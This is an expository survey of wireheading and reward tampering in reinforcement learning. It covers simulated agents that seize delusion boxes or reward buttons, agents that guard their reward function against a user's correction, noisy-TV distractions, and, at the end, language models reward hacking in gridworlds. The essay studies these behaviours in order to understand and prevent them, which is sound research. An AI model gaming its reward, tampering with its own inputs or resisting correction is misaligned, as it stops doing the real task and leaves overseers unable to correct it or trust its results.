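Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built small, approximate versions of these ideal agents that run in a web browser. In the usual task, an agent explores a maze on a ten-by-ten grid to find a dispenser, which gives a reward on about three steps in four. The wireheading demonstration adds a tile that lets the agent alter its own sensors. From then on, every observation comes with a reward of about 10¹⁶, roughly the largest whole number that the programming language handles reliably.

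The agent could plan only six steps ahead. At first it looked for the dispenser, but as soon as the tile was within six steps, it went straight to the tile. After that, every action brought the same enormous reward, so it had no reason to prefer one action to another.

The agent headed for the tile without ever having stood on it, so its model of the world must already have included the tile's effect. Its planning rule counted the altered reward like any other reward. A learner that had to discover the effect by trial might never step on the tile. Another of Aslanides's agents started with a strong but false belief that the neighbouring squares were traps, where it would lose 5 points a step forever. It stayed in its corner for the whole run, losing 1 point a step. Good planning couldn't correct the belief, because the agent could test it only by entering one of those squares, which its plan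 avoided.

### Caring about the world instead of the signal

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) looked for a way to avoid wireheading by considering his own dogs. He couldn't see them, but he was content because he believed they were resting in the kitchen. He was judging their welfare by his model of the world rather than by what he could see at that moment. A device that showed him happy dogs would have made his model less accurate without making the dogs any happier.

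Hibbard proposes building agents that work the same way. The agent first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations. It then uses the state of the world in that model to calculate utility, a number for how good things are.

In one of his examples, the world consists of three switches that usually run through a cycle of seven patterns, with a random slip about once in a hundred steps. The agent can see two of the switches, and its utility is 1 whenever it correctly names the position of the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, but it chooses not to. With its view intact, it is always right, because the third switch copies the position that one of the visible switches had a step earlier. If it overwrote its view, it would miss the slips. After 70 steps it would be right only about 72 per cent of the time, and eventually it would do no better than chance.

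The agent keeps observing only because the world can surprise it. Hibbard points out that without random slips, an agent that had learned the cycle would no longer need to observe. The designer must also describe what matters, such as a certain person's health, before the agent has built the model in which it will have to find that person. Hibbard thinks this is feasible for agents designed for the physical world, but he demonstrates the approach only in toy examples.

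Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, uses the same idea to explain why he doesn't become addicted to methamphetamine. He foresees that the drug would change his motives, so that he would stop valuing his health and the people close to him. Because he values them now, he judges that outcome to be bad, however much he might enjoy the drug later.

### Reward as evidence

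A designer who can't describe what matters may still recognise and reward it. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, therefore keep the reward signal, but their agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximise that function.

This isn't enough by itself. Suppose the agent is playing chess and can either keep the game level, which is worth 0, or lose. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that losing is worth +1. It could lose on purpose and fix its reward sensor at 1. Under its own rule of inference, it would then take the reward of 1 as proof that losing is good. The agent foresees that it will conclude this, so it values the plan at 1 and prefers it to a level game. Everitt and Hutter show that without a further restriction, the agent values every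 action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser would.

Their restriction uses the fact that the agent can predict its reward in two ways. From its knowledge of the world, including its sensor, it predicts a reward of 1 with certainty if it loses and fixes the sensor. From its beliefs about the utility function alone, it gives a reward of 1 after a loss a probability of only one third. Everitt and Hutter allow only actions for which the two predictions agree, which rules out fixing the sensor at 1. Losing with an honest sensor is worth

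⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓

so the agent keeps the game level. They compare this with looking for milk in the fridge. What you see there can change your mind, but your decision to look shouldn't, as it would if you also decided to hold a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

They also tried the rule in a simulation with 20 states. The ordinary agent always chose a state in which its sensor reported the maximum. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states in which its sensor was accurate.

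The proof assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and Everitt and Hutter offer only partial suggestions for ensuring this. It also covers just one action followed by one reward. It shows that the agent has no incentive to rig the sensor, but the agent is still unprotected if someone else rigs it.

### Tampering with the rule or with what it receives

The electrode and the delusion box interfere with reward at different points. A reward function takes information about the world and returns a number. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish tampering with the function itself from tampering with the information it receives. They put the rats' electrodes in the first group and the delusion box in the second. The robot that blocked its camera's view also belongs in the second group.

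They illustrate tampering with the reward function in a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. A user corrects the mistake if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. Its behaviour depends on which reward function it uses to judge its plans.

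| How the agent judges its plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the rewards it will receive, whatever the function is by then | Sets the pay for both to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By the present function, knowing that a changed function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| By the present function, as if its later actions would follow that function too | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds |
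| By the intended function, which it tries to learn | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |

The agent in the second row refuses to wirehead for the reason Hibbard refuses methamphetamine. It foresees that its aims would change and prevents this, but it protects its mistaken liking for rocks just as firmly. The agent in the third row accepts correction because it plans as though no correction could affect what it does later. For the same reason, it won't guard its reward function against accidents. The agent in the fourth row needs a correct account of how the user's behaviour reveals the intended function, and without one it may ignore a valid correction.

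Judging plans by the present reward function doesn't stop an agent from tampering with that function's inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can, in effect, tape small pictures of diamonds to its lens. The pictures raise its reward without any change to the reward function. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing reward on the agent's beliefs, as Hibbard does, because an agent that taped the pictures there knows they are pictures.

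This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent stores 90 per cent confidence in one state of the world as the pair (0.9, 0.1). If further training reverses the order of the pair, the same reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour, though nothing in the world has changed. The remedies also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the function, the agent might have a reason to change it, for example to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

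### Learning from what people do

Another proposal removes the reward signal. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, an agent and a person pursue the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is, so the agent has to infer it from what the person does. Some researchers argued that such an agent would have no incentive to corrupt its evidence, since it needs to learn the true reward function.

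*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a counterexample that can be pictured as two rooms. The person prefers room 1. In room 2, the agent's vision is faulty, so when the person tries to leave, the agent sees them trying to stay. The person's attempts to leave succeed half the time, so the agent sees someone who tries to stay and fails half the time. Either its vision is faulty, or the person likes room 2 but has limited control over their movements. The agent considers faults unlikely, so it concludes that the person likes room 2. It gets no contrary evidence in room 1, because nothing the person does there affects whether they move to room 2. The agent then keeps them both in room 2 for good, which is the worst possible outcome.

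This agent has a false belief that it can't test, much like Aslanides's agent in the corner, and doesn't set out to deceive itself. The example is also more contrived than an ordinary case of wireheading, and according to a footnote in the paper, these agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary reward learners. The example proves that the design isn't immune, but not that such an agent would seek out a delusion.

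The same paper attributes the problem to where the learner gets its evidence. An ordinary learner finds out how good a situation is only while in it, so it never gets evidence against a situation that inflates its own reward. An agent that can also learn about a situation from elsewhere, such as from stories or a supervisor's judgement, can work out the true reward if, for each situation, it has at least one source that it knows to be reliable. Otherwise, it needs more than 2q sources for each situation, where q is the largest number that could be corrupt. If one source may be corrupt, three are enough, because at least two will agree on the truth. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether an electrode is worth having could ask people who have had theirs removed.

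Without outside evidence, an agent can reduce the risk by not always seeking the highest reward. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, good situations are common, and at most one situation in a thousand is corrupt. An agent that always took the highest apparent reward could end up in a corrupt situation every time. If it instead chose at random among all the situations with an apparent reward of at least 0.97, and stayed in the one it chose, it would on average come within about 0.06 of the best possible reward.

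### Do trained agents want reward?

These remedies are for agents that would otherwise maximise their reward. Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, doubts that the usual training methods produce such agents. Suppose a program gets a reward whenever it puts away a piece of trash. According to Turner, the reward strengthens whatever computations were active at the time, such as those for recognising trash and moving towards it. The program may end up seeking trash to put away without ever aiming for reward.

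Turner's argument fits the policy-gradient learners described at the beginning. Reward determines how training adjusts their policy, but it need not affect how the finished policy chooses an action. AIXI, by contrast, chooses actions by their expected reward. If a policy-gradient learner had never stepped on Aslanides's tile, training would not push it towards the tile, however large the reward there. If it stepped on the tile by accident, though, training would push it very strongly to return. Turner's argument therefore gives a reason why a learner might never start wireheading, but doesn't show that a learner would stop once it had started.

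The writer Gwern Branwen objects that even a simple training method can produce an agent that pursues reward. In his example, a program chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A small network with no memory learns to choose left. If the levers then swap, it keeps choosing left until further training slowly changes its habit. The same method can also train a network that has a memory and sees its past rewards. After a swap, this network may choose the wrong lever about five times and then change to the other without further training, because it has learned to follow the reward.

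The example shows that a training method without planning can produce an agent that tracks reward, but it is weaker evidence about wireheading. The network uses reward to identify the better of two familiar levers, and it would stay with a lever that gave a fake reward. That doesn't mean it would look for a third lever or try to interfere with the machine that counts the rewards.

Other critics argue that training might lead to a more general interest in reward, because the ratings people give a program's work rarely match the task perfectly. A program that considers what will earn the highest rating can then score slightly higher than one that just does the task well, so training should favour it. The opposing argument is that training has other tendencies, which may favour a policy that earns lower ratings. A capable program with settled aims might also avoid situations in which reward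 and task differ, as people avoid addictive drugs, and then training could never teach it to put reward ahead of the task.

Turner's prediction that deep reinforcement learning agents will not primarily value reward is thus too general. The weaker claim that they may not primarily value it is easier to defend. Whether an agent does will depend on the learning method, what the agent can observe and remember, and how often reward failed to match performance on the task during training.

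### Knowing about a reward and expecting it

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes considers learners that plan as people do. Such a learner imagines what a plan would lead to, and a learned predictor estimates how rewarding that would be. The learner can't check the estimate against its reward system if the imagined outcome has never happened. It has to wait for the reward before the prediction error can correct the predictor.

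This explains how a person can know that heroin would produce an exceptionally strong reward signal and still decline it. That knowledge is part of their model of the world and doesn't by itself make the plan attractive. When they imagine taking heroin, they think of illness and of the people they would hurt, and the predictor gives the plan a low value.

Byrnes also appeals to blocking. A child learns that sweets are good, and years later learns that they work by causing certain signals in the brain. The sweets already predict the reward, so no prediction error remains to make the signals attractive. Timing may matter too, since the brain may give credit mainly to what came just before an unexpected reward, and the reward signal arrives too late. For these reasons, Byrnes expects most people to have a weak desire for reward that competes with their other desires, rather than to care about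 reward alone.

Knowing and expecting can't be completely separate, though. A person who has never taken heroin may have had morphine in hospital or enjoyed being drunk, and the predictor can generalise from these experiences. The argument from blocking also depends on the prediction-error account of dopamine, which is still disputed.

Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about suffering and artificial intelligence, argues that agents may escape wireheading because they are either too simple to find it or wise enough to refuse it. That would leave the agents in between most at risk. But planning better doesn't make an agent refuse. AIXI plans as well as any agent could, and it uses the delusion box, so an agent that is wise in Tomasik's sense must care about something besides reward.

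### A person offered an electrode

Suppose a surgeon offers an electrode to a person who has never tried one. The person understands what it does and believes that it works. The table applies each account to this offer.

| Account | Before the first use | After the first use |
|---|---|---|
| Ring and Orseau's reward-maximiser | Accepts | Keeps using it, and protects their own health and the power supply |
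| Hibbard's agent with aims about the world | Declines | Gives it up, unless the current has changed those aims |
| Everitt and colleagues' agent that protects its present aims | Declines, and takes precautions against it | Protects the new aims as firmly as the old ones |
| Everitt and Hutter's agent that treats reward as evidence | Declines, because the bliss would come however life was going | May take the bliss as proof that life is going well |
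| An agent that infers what is good from other people's choices | May accept, if it sees users pressing all day | Learns nothing new from the current itself |
| Turner's learner, whose reward strengthens what it has done | Feels no special pull | Presses more and more |
| Gwern's network, which tracks recent reward | Accepts only if it has learned to try new sources of reward | Prefers it after a few presses, and drops it soon after the current stops |
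| Byrnes's planner with a learned predictor | Probably declines, with some temptation | Finds it much more attractive, but may still resist |

Tomasik's wise agent would decline the electrode, and if it did use it once, it would then give it up, provided its judgement was still intact. His simple agent was protected by not having found the electrode, and it loses that protection because the surgeon has found the electrode for it.

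A refusal is weak evidence about which account is right. Seven of the eight accounts in the table allow for it, and even a reward-maximiser would refuse if it distrusted the surgeon or expected the operation to shorten its life. The philosopher Robert Nozick removed most of these practical objections in 1974 with his experience machine, which would give a person a lifetime of convincing, pleasant experiences. Everitt and Hutter remark that a reward-maximiser would enter it, while an agent with aims about the world would not. People who refuse are therefore probably not pure reward-maximisers, unless they don't believe the promise. But we can't tell from their refusal whether they have aims about the world, as Hibbard thinks, or a predictor that has never experienced the machine, as Byrnes would say.

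What people do after the first use could tell these two apart. A trial session should make little difference to the choice if a person's aims concern the world and the current doesn't change those aims, but it should make the electrode much more tempting if a learned predictor makes the choice, even if the person learns no new fact about it. The woman who turned her thalamic stimulator up all day, begged for limits and then demanded it back fits the second description better. Byrnes expects a learned predictor to produce inconsistent wishes like hers, because the same plan can look good or bad depending on how a person thinks about it. But she had accepted the electrode as a treatment for pain, so her case doesn't show whether she would have refused it as a source of pleasure.

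A person who expects the first use to change what they want has good reason to decide beforehand, and perhaps to make the decision hard to reverse. A planner that maximises reward has no such reason, because the first use would only make it more certain of something it already expected.

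## A simulated agent with a button that satisfies its needs

Ring and Orseau's planner uses the delusion box because nothing else could bring it more reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave a learning program a button as an alternative to its task. By the program's own measure of reward, doing the task would have brought it about twice as much as relying on the button. Yet in almost every run with the button, the program failed to learn the task.

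### A reward for relieving needs

Metoyer's reward comes from a theory of hunger, thirst and similar drives. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) describe the body by quantities such as temperature and blood sugar, each with an ideal level. An animal's *drive* measures how far these quantities are from those levels, and its reward is how much the drive falls. Food is therefore more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one. Keramati and Gutkin prove that if an animal discounts the future, the policy that brings it the most reward also keeps its body closest to the ideal over time.

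Such a reward stops once the needs are met, and some writers on AI safety see this as a protection. *Preventing Goodheart with homeostatic rewards* (2022) argues that animals evolved the same mechanism, which stops them from overdoing things that are good in moderation, such as eating. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* says that objectives an agent can fully satisfy are likely to be much safer than objectives it maximises without limit. Metoyer tested whether limiting the reward stops an ordinary learner from exploiting it.

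The agent starts in one of two rooms on a small grid. It has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal in the other room within 640 steps, and it sees only a seven-by-seven patch of the grid. Reaching the goal at step t gives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/640, so a quick solution is rewarded with nearly 1. The shortest solutions take between 9 and 26 steps.

The agent also has three needs, which are to see new views, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step, up to 1. A view that the agent hasn't yet seen in that attempt lowers the first need by 0.1. Picking up the key brings the second need down to zero, and opening the door does the same for the third. The drive D is the sum of the squared needs, so at the start it is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. On every step the agent receives

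D before the step − D after the step

These needs suit the task because the key and the door are on the way to the goal. With the task reward alone, the program learned to solve the task in 11 of 20 runs. When Metoyer added the needs, growing by 1/160 per step, the program learned to solve it in all 20.

One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing. Metoyer then turned it into the button by making it set all three needs to zero. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, pressing it tampers with the information the reward function receives.

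### Why the button can't pay more than 0.75

Over three steps, the agent's reward from its needs is

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃

As with the potential-based bonuses for the bicycle, the middle terms cancel, and only the first drive and the last remain. With discounting, the total over T steps is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_T₋₁) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T

The drive is never negative, so both subtracted amounts are zero or more, and the total can't exceed D₀ = 0.75. This holds for every policy, because pressing the button only sets D to zero, a value D could have had anyway.

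Suppose the needs grow by 1/160 per step and the agent presses the button immediately, receiving the full reward of 0.75. Seven steps later, each need is at most 7/160, or about 0.04, and the drive is about 0.006. The agent has lost about 0.006 in reward as the drive rose, and pressing the button again only recovers that amount.

An agent that never reaches the goal therefore earns at most 0.75. In a layout where the shortest solution has 17 steps, an agent that presses once and then walks to the goal gets 0.75 for the press and, with γ at 0.99, about 0.82 for the goal. Its total is roughly 1.55 after a small loss for the needs that grow on the way. Metoyer replayed solutions on 200 layouts and found that the best ones, which press once or twice, always returned at least 1.46.

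The button adds very little for an agent that knows the task, because the key and the door relieve the same needs. On a simplified grid, with a growth of 1/160, the best policy with the button earned only 0.012 more than the best policy without it.

### What the agents learned

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Each run lasted two million steps and counted as solved if the agent reached the goal in at least 90 per cent of its attempts near the end. In some settings, the program also rescaled its estimates of how much better or worse than expected each action had turned out, so that they had the same spread before every update. In the second task, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball.

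| Task | Growth of needs per step | Feedback rescaled | Solved without button | Solved with button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door and key | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Door and key | 1/160 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Door and key | 1/40 | Yes | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Door and key | 1/40 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Key, door and ball | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The program solved the first task in 71 of 80 runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it. When Metoyer replayed the final policies from the runs with the button, they earned a typical total of 0.69 to 0.72, which is close to the cap but less than half of what a good solution earns. The agents' average drive was below 0.05, so their needs were almost completely satisfied.

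With slow-growing needs, the agents pressed the button on 6 or 10 per cent of steps, depending on the rescaling, and with fast-growing needs on 27 or 19 per cent. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press it on 14 per cent. None of the agents pressed it constantly, as Olds's rats did. Their policies were still nearly random after two million steps, with entropy, a measure of randomness, typically between 1.84 and 1.94 out of a maximum of 1.95 for seven actions. The agents picked up the key in most attempts but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent.

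Few of the agents had learned the task and then given it up for the button. All but one of the 80 reached the goal by chance at some point, typically within the first 30,000 steps. But of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only seven had ever begun to reach it regularly. As Metoyer concludes, the program mainly failed to learn the task, and its rate of pressing adjusted to how fast the needs grew.

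The agents could almost certainly have done better, even with such a narrow view of the grid. The same program, with the same view, learned to reach the goal when the button did nothing. Those policies would have earned well over 0.75 in the runs with the button. The agents were therefore doing badly by their own reward, unlike the bicycle rider, which earned the most reward by circling.

Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random presses the button about 91 times in 640 steps, which is enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the 0.75. After that, the needs no longer guide it towards the goal. At the start, picking up the key relieves a need of 0.5 and gives a reward of about 0.25. A few steps after a button press, the same need is only about 0.04, and picking up the key gives a reward of about 0.002.

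The button must have done some harm beyond removing this guidance, because the program solved 11 of 20 runs when it had no needs. Metoyer suspects that when the program rescales its feedback, the frequent small rewards for relief overwhelm the rare reward for reaching the goal. The runs without rescaling can't test this explanation, because without it the program failed all 20 runs even when it had only the task reward.

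Another possible cause is a small bonus for keeping the policy random. Such bonuses are common because they stop a learner from settling on a policy too early. If the reward for relief hardly distinguishes one policy from another, even a small bonus might keep the policy near random. Metoyer used the same bonus in every run, so the experiments can't show whether a smaller one would have prevented the failure. A programming flaw also kept door openings from affecting the reward during the first attempt in each copy of the game, and the flaw's effect is unknown.

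### Charging for each press

Metoyer then charged the agent for each press, with a growth of 1/160 and rescaled feedback.

| Cost per press | Solved | Typical share of steps with a press | Typical length of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1 per cent | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3 per cent | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0 per cent | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0 per cent | 22 steps |

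On the simplified grid, the best policy stops using the button once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer expected a poor learner to keep using it at higher penalties, and predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would return the agent to its task in only 3 of 20 runs. The agent returned to its task in all 20.

A rough calculation suggests why a penalty of 0.1 per press was enough. If an agent presses on one step in seven for a long time, its total discounted penalty is about 14 times the penalty for one press. At 0.01 per press, the total is 0.14, which leaves the agent most of the 0.75. At 0.1, the total is 1.4, so an agent acting at random loses more than relief could ever bring and gains immediately by pressing less. Metoyer didn't try any penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exact point at which the task recovers is unknown.

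To use this remedy, a designer has to know which action tampers with the reward and be able to penalize it in a way the agent can't also tamper with. The penalty must also be large enough to deter a learner that is still acting nearly at random. The simplified grid was a poor guide to how large that is. With a penalty of 0.01, the best policy in the grid presses the button once, but the trained agents typically pressed it 27 times per attempt.

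### Predictions that failed

Metoyer recorded predictions before most of the experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. Several of these concerned a different habit that appeared without the button. When the needs grew quickly, many agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again because each pick-up relieved a need, which Metoyer calls *farming*. No agent farmed at a growth rate of 1/160, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30.

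Farming earned even less than pressing the button. At a growth of 1/20, the agents that farmed earned −0.94 on average, because their other two needs stayed close to the maximum while they played with the key. A solution to the task would have earned at least 0.97.

Metoyer tested whether agents farm because they discover farming first, settle into the habit and never find the goal. The test started agents in the room with the goal early in training, and Metoyer predicted that at most 4 of 20 would then farm. Instead, 10 of 20 did, compared with 9 of 20 without the head start, so this simple explanation is probably wrong. The agents with the button had also found the goal early. But an agent that starts beside the goal may still not learn how to get there from the other room, so the test doesn't rule out every way an early habit could persist.

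Short-sightedness doesn't explain farming well either. Metoyer had a formula for how tempting farming should be, and it predicted that lowering the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.95 would leave at most 2 farmers out of 10, but there were still 7, as many as before.

In the task with the ball, Metoyer predicted that 12 of 20 agents would farm at the fastest growth, but none were farming by the end. Early in training they typically peaked at about 28 pick-ups per attempt, then stopped farming without help, and all 20 solved the task. This may be because the task was easier to learn, but Metoyer didn't test that explanation.

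In the door-and-key task, none of 60 agents farmed when Metoyer turned off the rescaling, compared with 27 of 60 when it was on. But without rescaling, the program could not learn from the task reward alone, so a designer who used this remedy would have to know that some other signal could guide the agent.

### Searching for something new

Penalizing button presses changes the reward. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley instead tried ignoring the reward while evolving small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The usual method scores each network by how close its robot ends up to the goal and breeds the next generation from the best, which makes a dead end near the goal a local optimum.

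In *novelty search*, a network scores well if its robot ends up far from where other robots have ended up. The score does not depend on the goal, but the search stops when a robot reaches it.

| Maze | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Rewarding novelty | Choosing parents at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, following the score was no better than choosing parents at random. In the medium maze, it always worked but took about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports a similar result in an even more deceptive maze. In 100 runs of each method, following the score never succeeded, novelty search succeeded 48 times, and a variant that rewards unexpected behaviour succeeded 67 times.

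In the row of behaviours with rewards of 5, 4, 3, 4, 7 and 9, a novelty searcher that starts at the 5 moves on to the 4 and the 3 because they are new, and eventually reaches the 9. But novelty alone won't make it stay there, so someone has to recognise a good result and keep it.

The designer also has to decide in advance which differences in behaviour count. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by their final positions, which suits a maze. Even when they divided the maze into only 16 squares and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical, the search usually worked, though it took about three times as long.

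The range of possible behaviours mattered more. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, a robot could always reach somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and following the score solved it in 2.

Nobody has tried novelty search on Metoyer's button, and the result would probably depend on how the designer described behaviour. If only the agent's final position counted, pressing the button would not count as new behaviour, because it leaves the agent where it was. If the description also included the agent's needs, the agent could produce new combinations of position and need by pressing at different moments, without opening the door.

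### Curiosity and the noisy television

A designer can also keep the task reward and add a bonus for curiosity. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), the bonus is the error an agent makes when it predicts what it will see next. The agent seeks out what it can't yet predict and loses interest once it can. In a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last, agents given the task reward alone never found it. Agents that also got the curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

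Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. The agents can't learn to predict a random channel, so the television keeps giving them the bonus. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Like Metoyer's button, the television can be used at any time and doesn't help with the task. But it can give the bonus without limit, whereas the button could give only 0.75 in total.

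Other experiments differ on how much harm such a *noisy TV* does. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes an agent that had only a curiosity bonus, on a grid where half the squares were random. Early on, 11 per cent of its visits were to the predictable half, and by step 15,000 almost none were. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), agents with both a goal and a novelty bonus spent two to four times as long in the room with the television as agents of another design, but their success rate fell by only about 11 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the others. A task reward may limit the damage, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

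Some bonuses are highest when the agent pursues the distraction, so a better search for the best policy would only find the distraction sooner. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove this for a machine with an alarm that may or may not ever ring. At the start, the agent must choose between two permanent modes. In one, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display stays dark. In the other, it can play with a display whose random patterns follow a rule it already knows. An agent that plays earns the highest bonuses for surprising observations and for having control over what comes next. It also earns the highest bonus for rarely seen patterns if the machine runs for at least 64 steps. But it never learns whether the alarm will ring unless it does, because silence so far doesn't rule out a later alarm.

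One solution is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for making errors. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, soon after the problem appeared. An agent can't get better at predicting a television that stays unpredictable, so it should earn no reward for watching.

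Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use a second network to predict what the agent's error would have been before its latest round of learning. The agent's bonus is the difference between this predicted error and its current error. They tested the method in a game where a car builds up speed to climb a hill, and measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could freeze the car and see random numbers instead.

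| What earned the bonus | Covered without noise | Covered with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in prediction | 77 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91 per cent | 61 per cent |
| Error in predicting features linked to the agent's own actions | 91 per cent | 13 per cent |

Rewarding improvement lost the least coverage to noise, but it covered less than the other two methods when there was no noise. With only five runs per method, the difference between 67 and 61 per cent could easily be due to chance. A designer choosing between these bonuses would have to know whether the agent is likely to meet a source of noise.

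Hou and colleagues point out that rival methods need either strong assumptions about which situations are alike or a great deal of data before they can separate noise from real novelty. Counting visits works in small grids but not where almost every view is unique. Another method gives the agent a bonus for information gained about the world. Viteri and colleagues prove that the undiscounted total of this bonus always rewards better exploration if the agent starts with a finite list of possible worlds and gives each a nonzero probability. The designer would therefore have to include the real world in that list.

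The needs in Metoyer's simulation were not a good source of curiosity. Without the button, agents with a bonus for views they had rarely seen in that attempt solved the task in 17 of 20 runs. Agents with only the need for new views solved it in 11 of 20 runs when the need grew at a rate of 1/640, and in none when it grew at 1/160. Metoyer didn't test whether an agent would also exploit the curiosity bonus if it could erase its memory of what it had seen.

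### Changing how the learner adjusts

A learner can also get stuck with an honest reward and no distractions. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give an example with three actions that pay 1, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy-gradient learner starts by choosing them 1, 5 and 94 per cent of the time, so it earns about 0.15 on average. Each update favours an action in proportion to

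its probability × (its reward − the average reward)

For the best action this is 0.01 × 0.85, or 0.0085. For the second-best it is 0.05 × 0.75, or about 0.038, more than four times as much. The learner therefore shifts towards the second-best action, which has a reward of 0.9. Once it chooses that action almost every time, the best action is rare and only slightly better than average, so its probability rises very slowly. The learner needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action, even though each update used the exact slope.

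Escape can take much longer. In one experiment in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a learner with a bad starting point strongly favored the wrong action for about eight million updates. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) proves that the delay grows exponentially in some tasks with many steps, and that the learner can at first become less likely to choose the best action.

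Mei and Osband suggest giving more weight to rarely chosen actions that turn out better than average, and very little weight to rare ones that turn out badly. In the ordinary method, bad actions lower the average, which makes the second-best action look good and strengthens the learner's preference for it. With the new weights, the learner in their example escaped this preference much faster.

The designer doesn't need to know which action is best, but the proof assumes that the learner can adjust its behaviour in each situation separately. Most neural networks can't do this, because the same connections affect behaviour in many situations. Mei and Osband give an example of such a learner getting stuck even with their method. In a test with a neural network and images of handwritten digits, their method still recovered from bad starts faster than the ordinary method.

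A bonus for randomness, like the one in Metoyer's program, can also help, but it must shrink over time, or the learner will never commit to the best action. In the 2020 study of convergence rates, the bonus shrinks on a schedule that depends on the difference in reward between the best and second-best actions. A learner doesn't normally know this difference before it has solved the problem.

These two remedies are for a learner that has become too sure of the wrong action. Metoyer's agents were still choosing almost at random, so a larger bonus for randomness could have made things worse. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that a policy-gradient learner can also make almost no progress for a number of updates proportional to the number of actions. Metoyer's agents had only seven actions, but a solution takes a sequence of 9 to 26 of them, so the number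 of possible sequences is enormous.

*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) explains that the ordinary method looks for a better action at one step while assuming that the policy stays the same at all later steps. If the learner's policies are limited in what they can express, the method may find no improvement even though a better policy exists. The paper proposes considering changes to k steps at a time, which may help when a better policy requires more than one change at once.

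In the earlier example, two changes of habit help only when made together. A learner with a k of at least 2 would consider both at once and detect the gain directly. A task that required ten changes together might need a k of 10. With seven actions per step, there are 49 possible sequences of two steps and more than 280 million of ten, so the designer needs a good idea of how far ahead the learner has to plan.

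## Language models that circle for points or grade themselves

Metoyer's agents began by acting at random and were still close to random after two million steps. By contrast, a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, has already learned from an enormous amount of text, so it can read a map, guess what a game is about and head for the likely goal on its first attempt. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks such as programming. Its early competence should help it find good policies, but can also lead it to settle on the first one that works.

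### On and off the same arrow

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) looked for this in the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017. In several of the games, the player receives an observed reward, while a hidden score measures what the designer wanted. Çağatan and Zhao drew each grid in text characters and had a language model choose one move at a time, for up to 50 moves. The prompt showed the grid and listed the possible moves, but didn't explain the aim or what earned reward.

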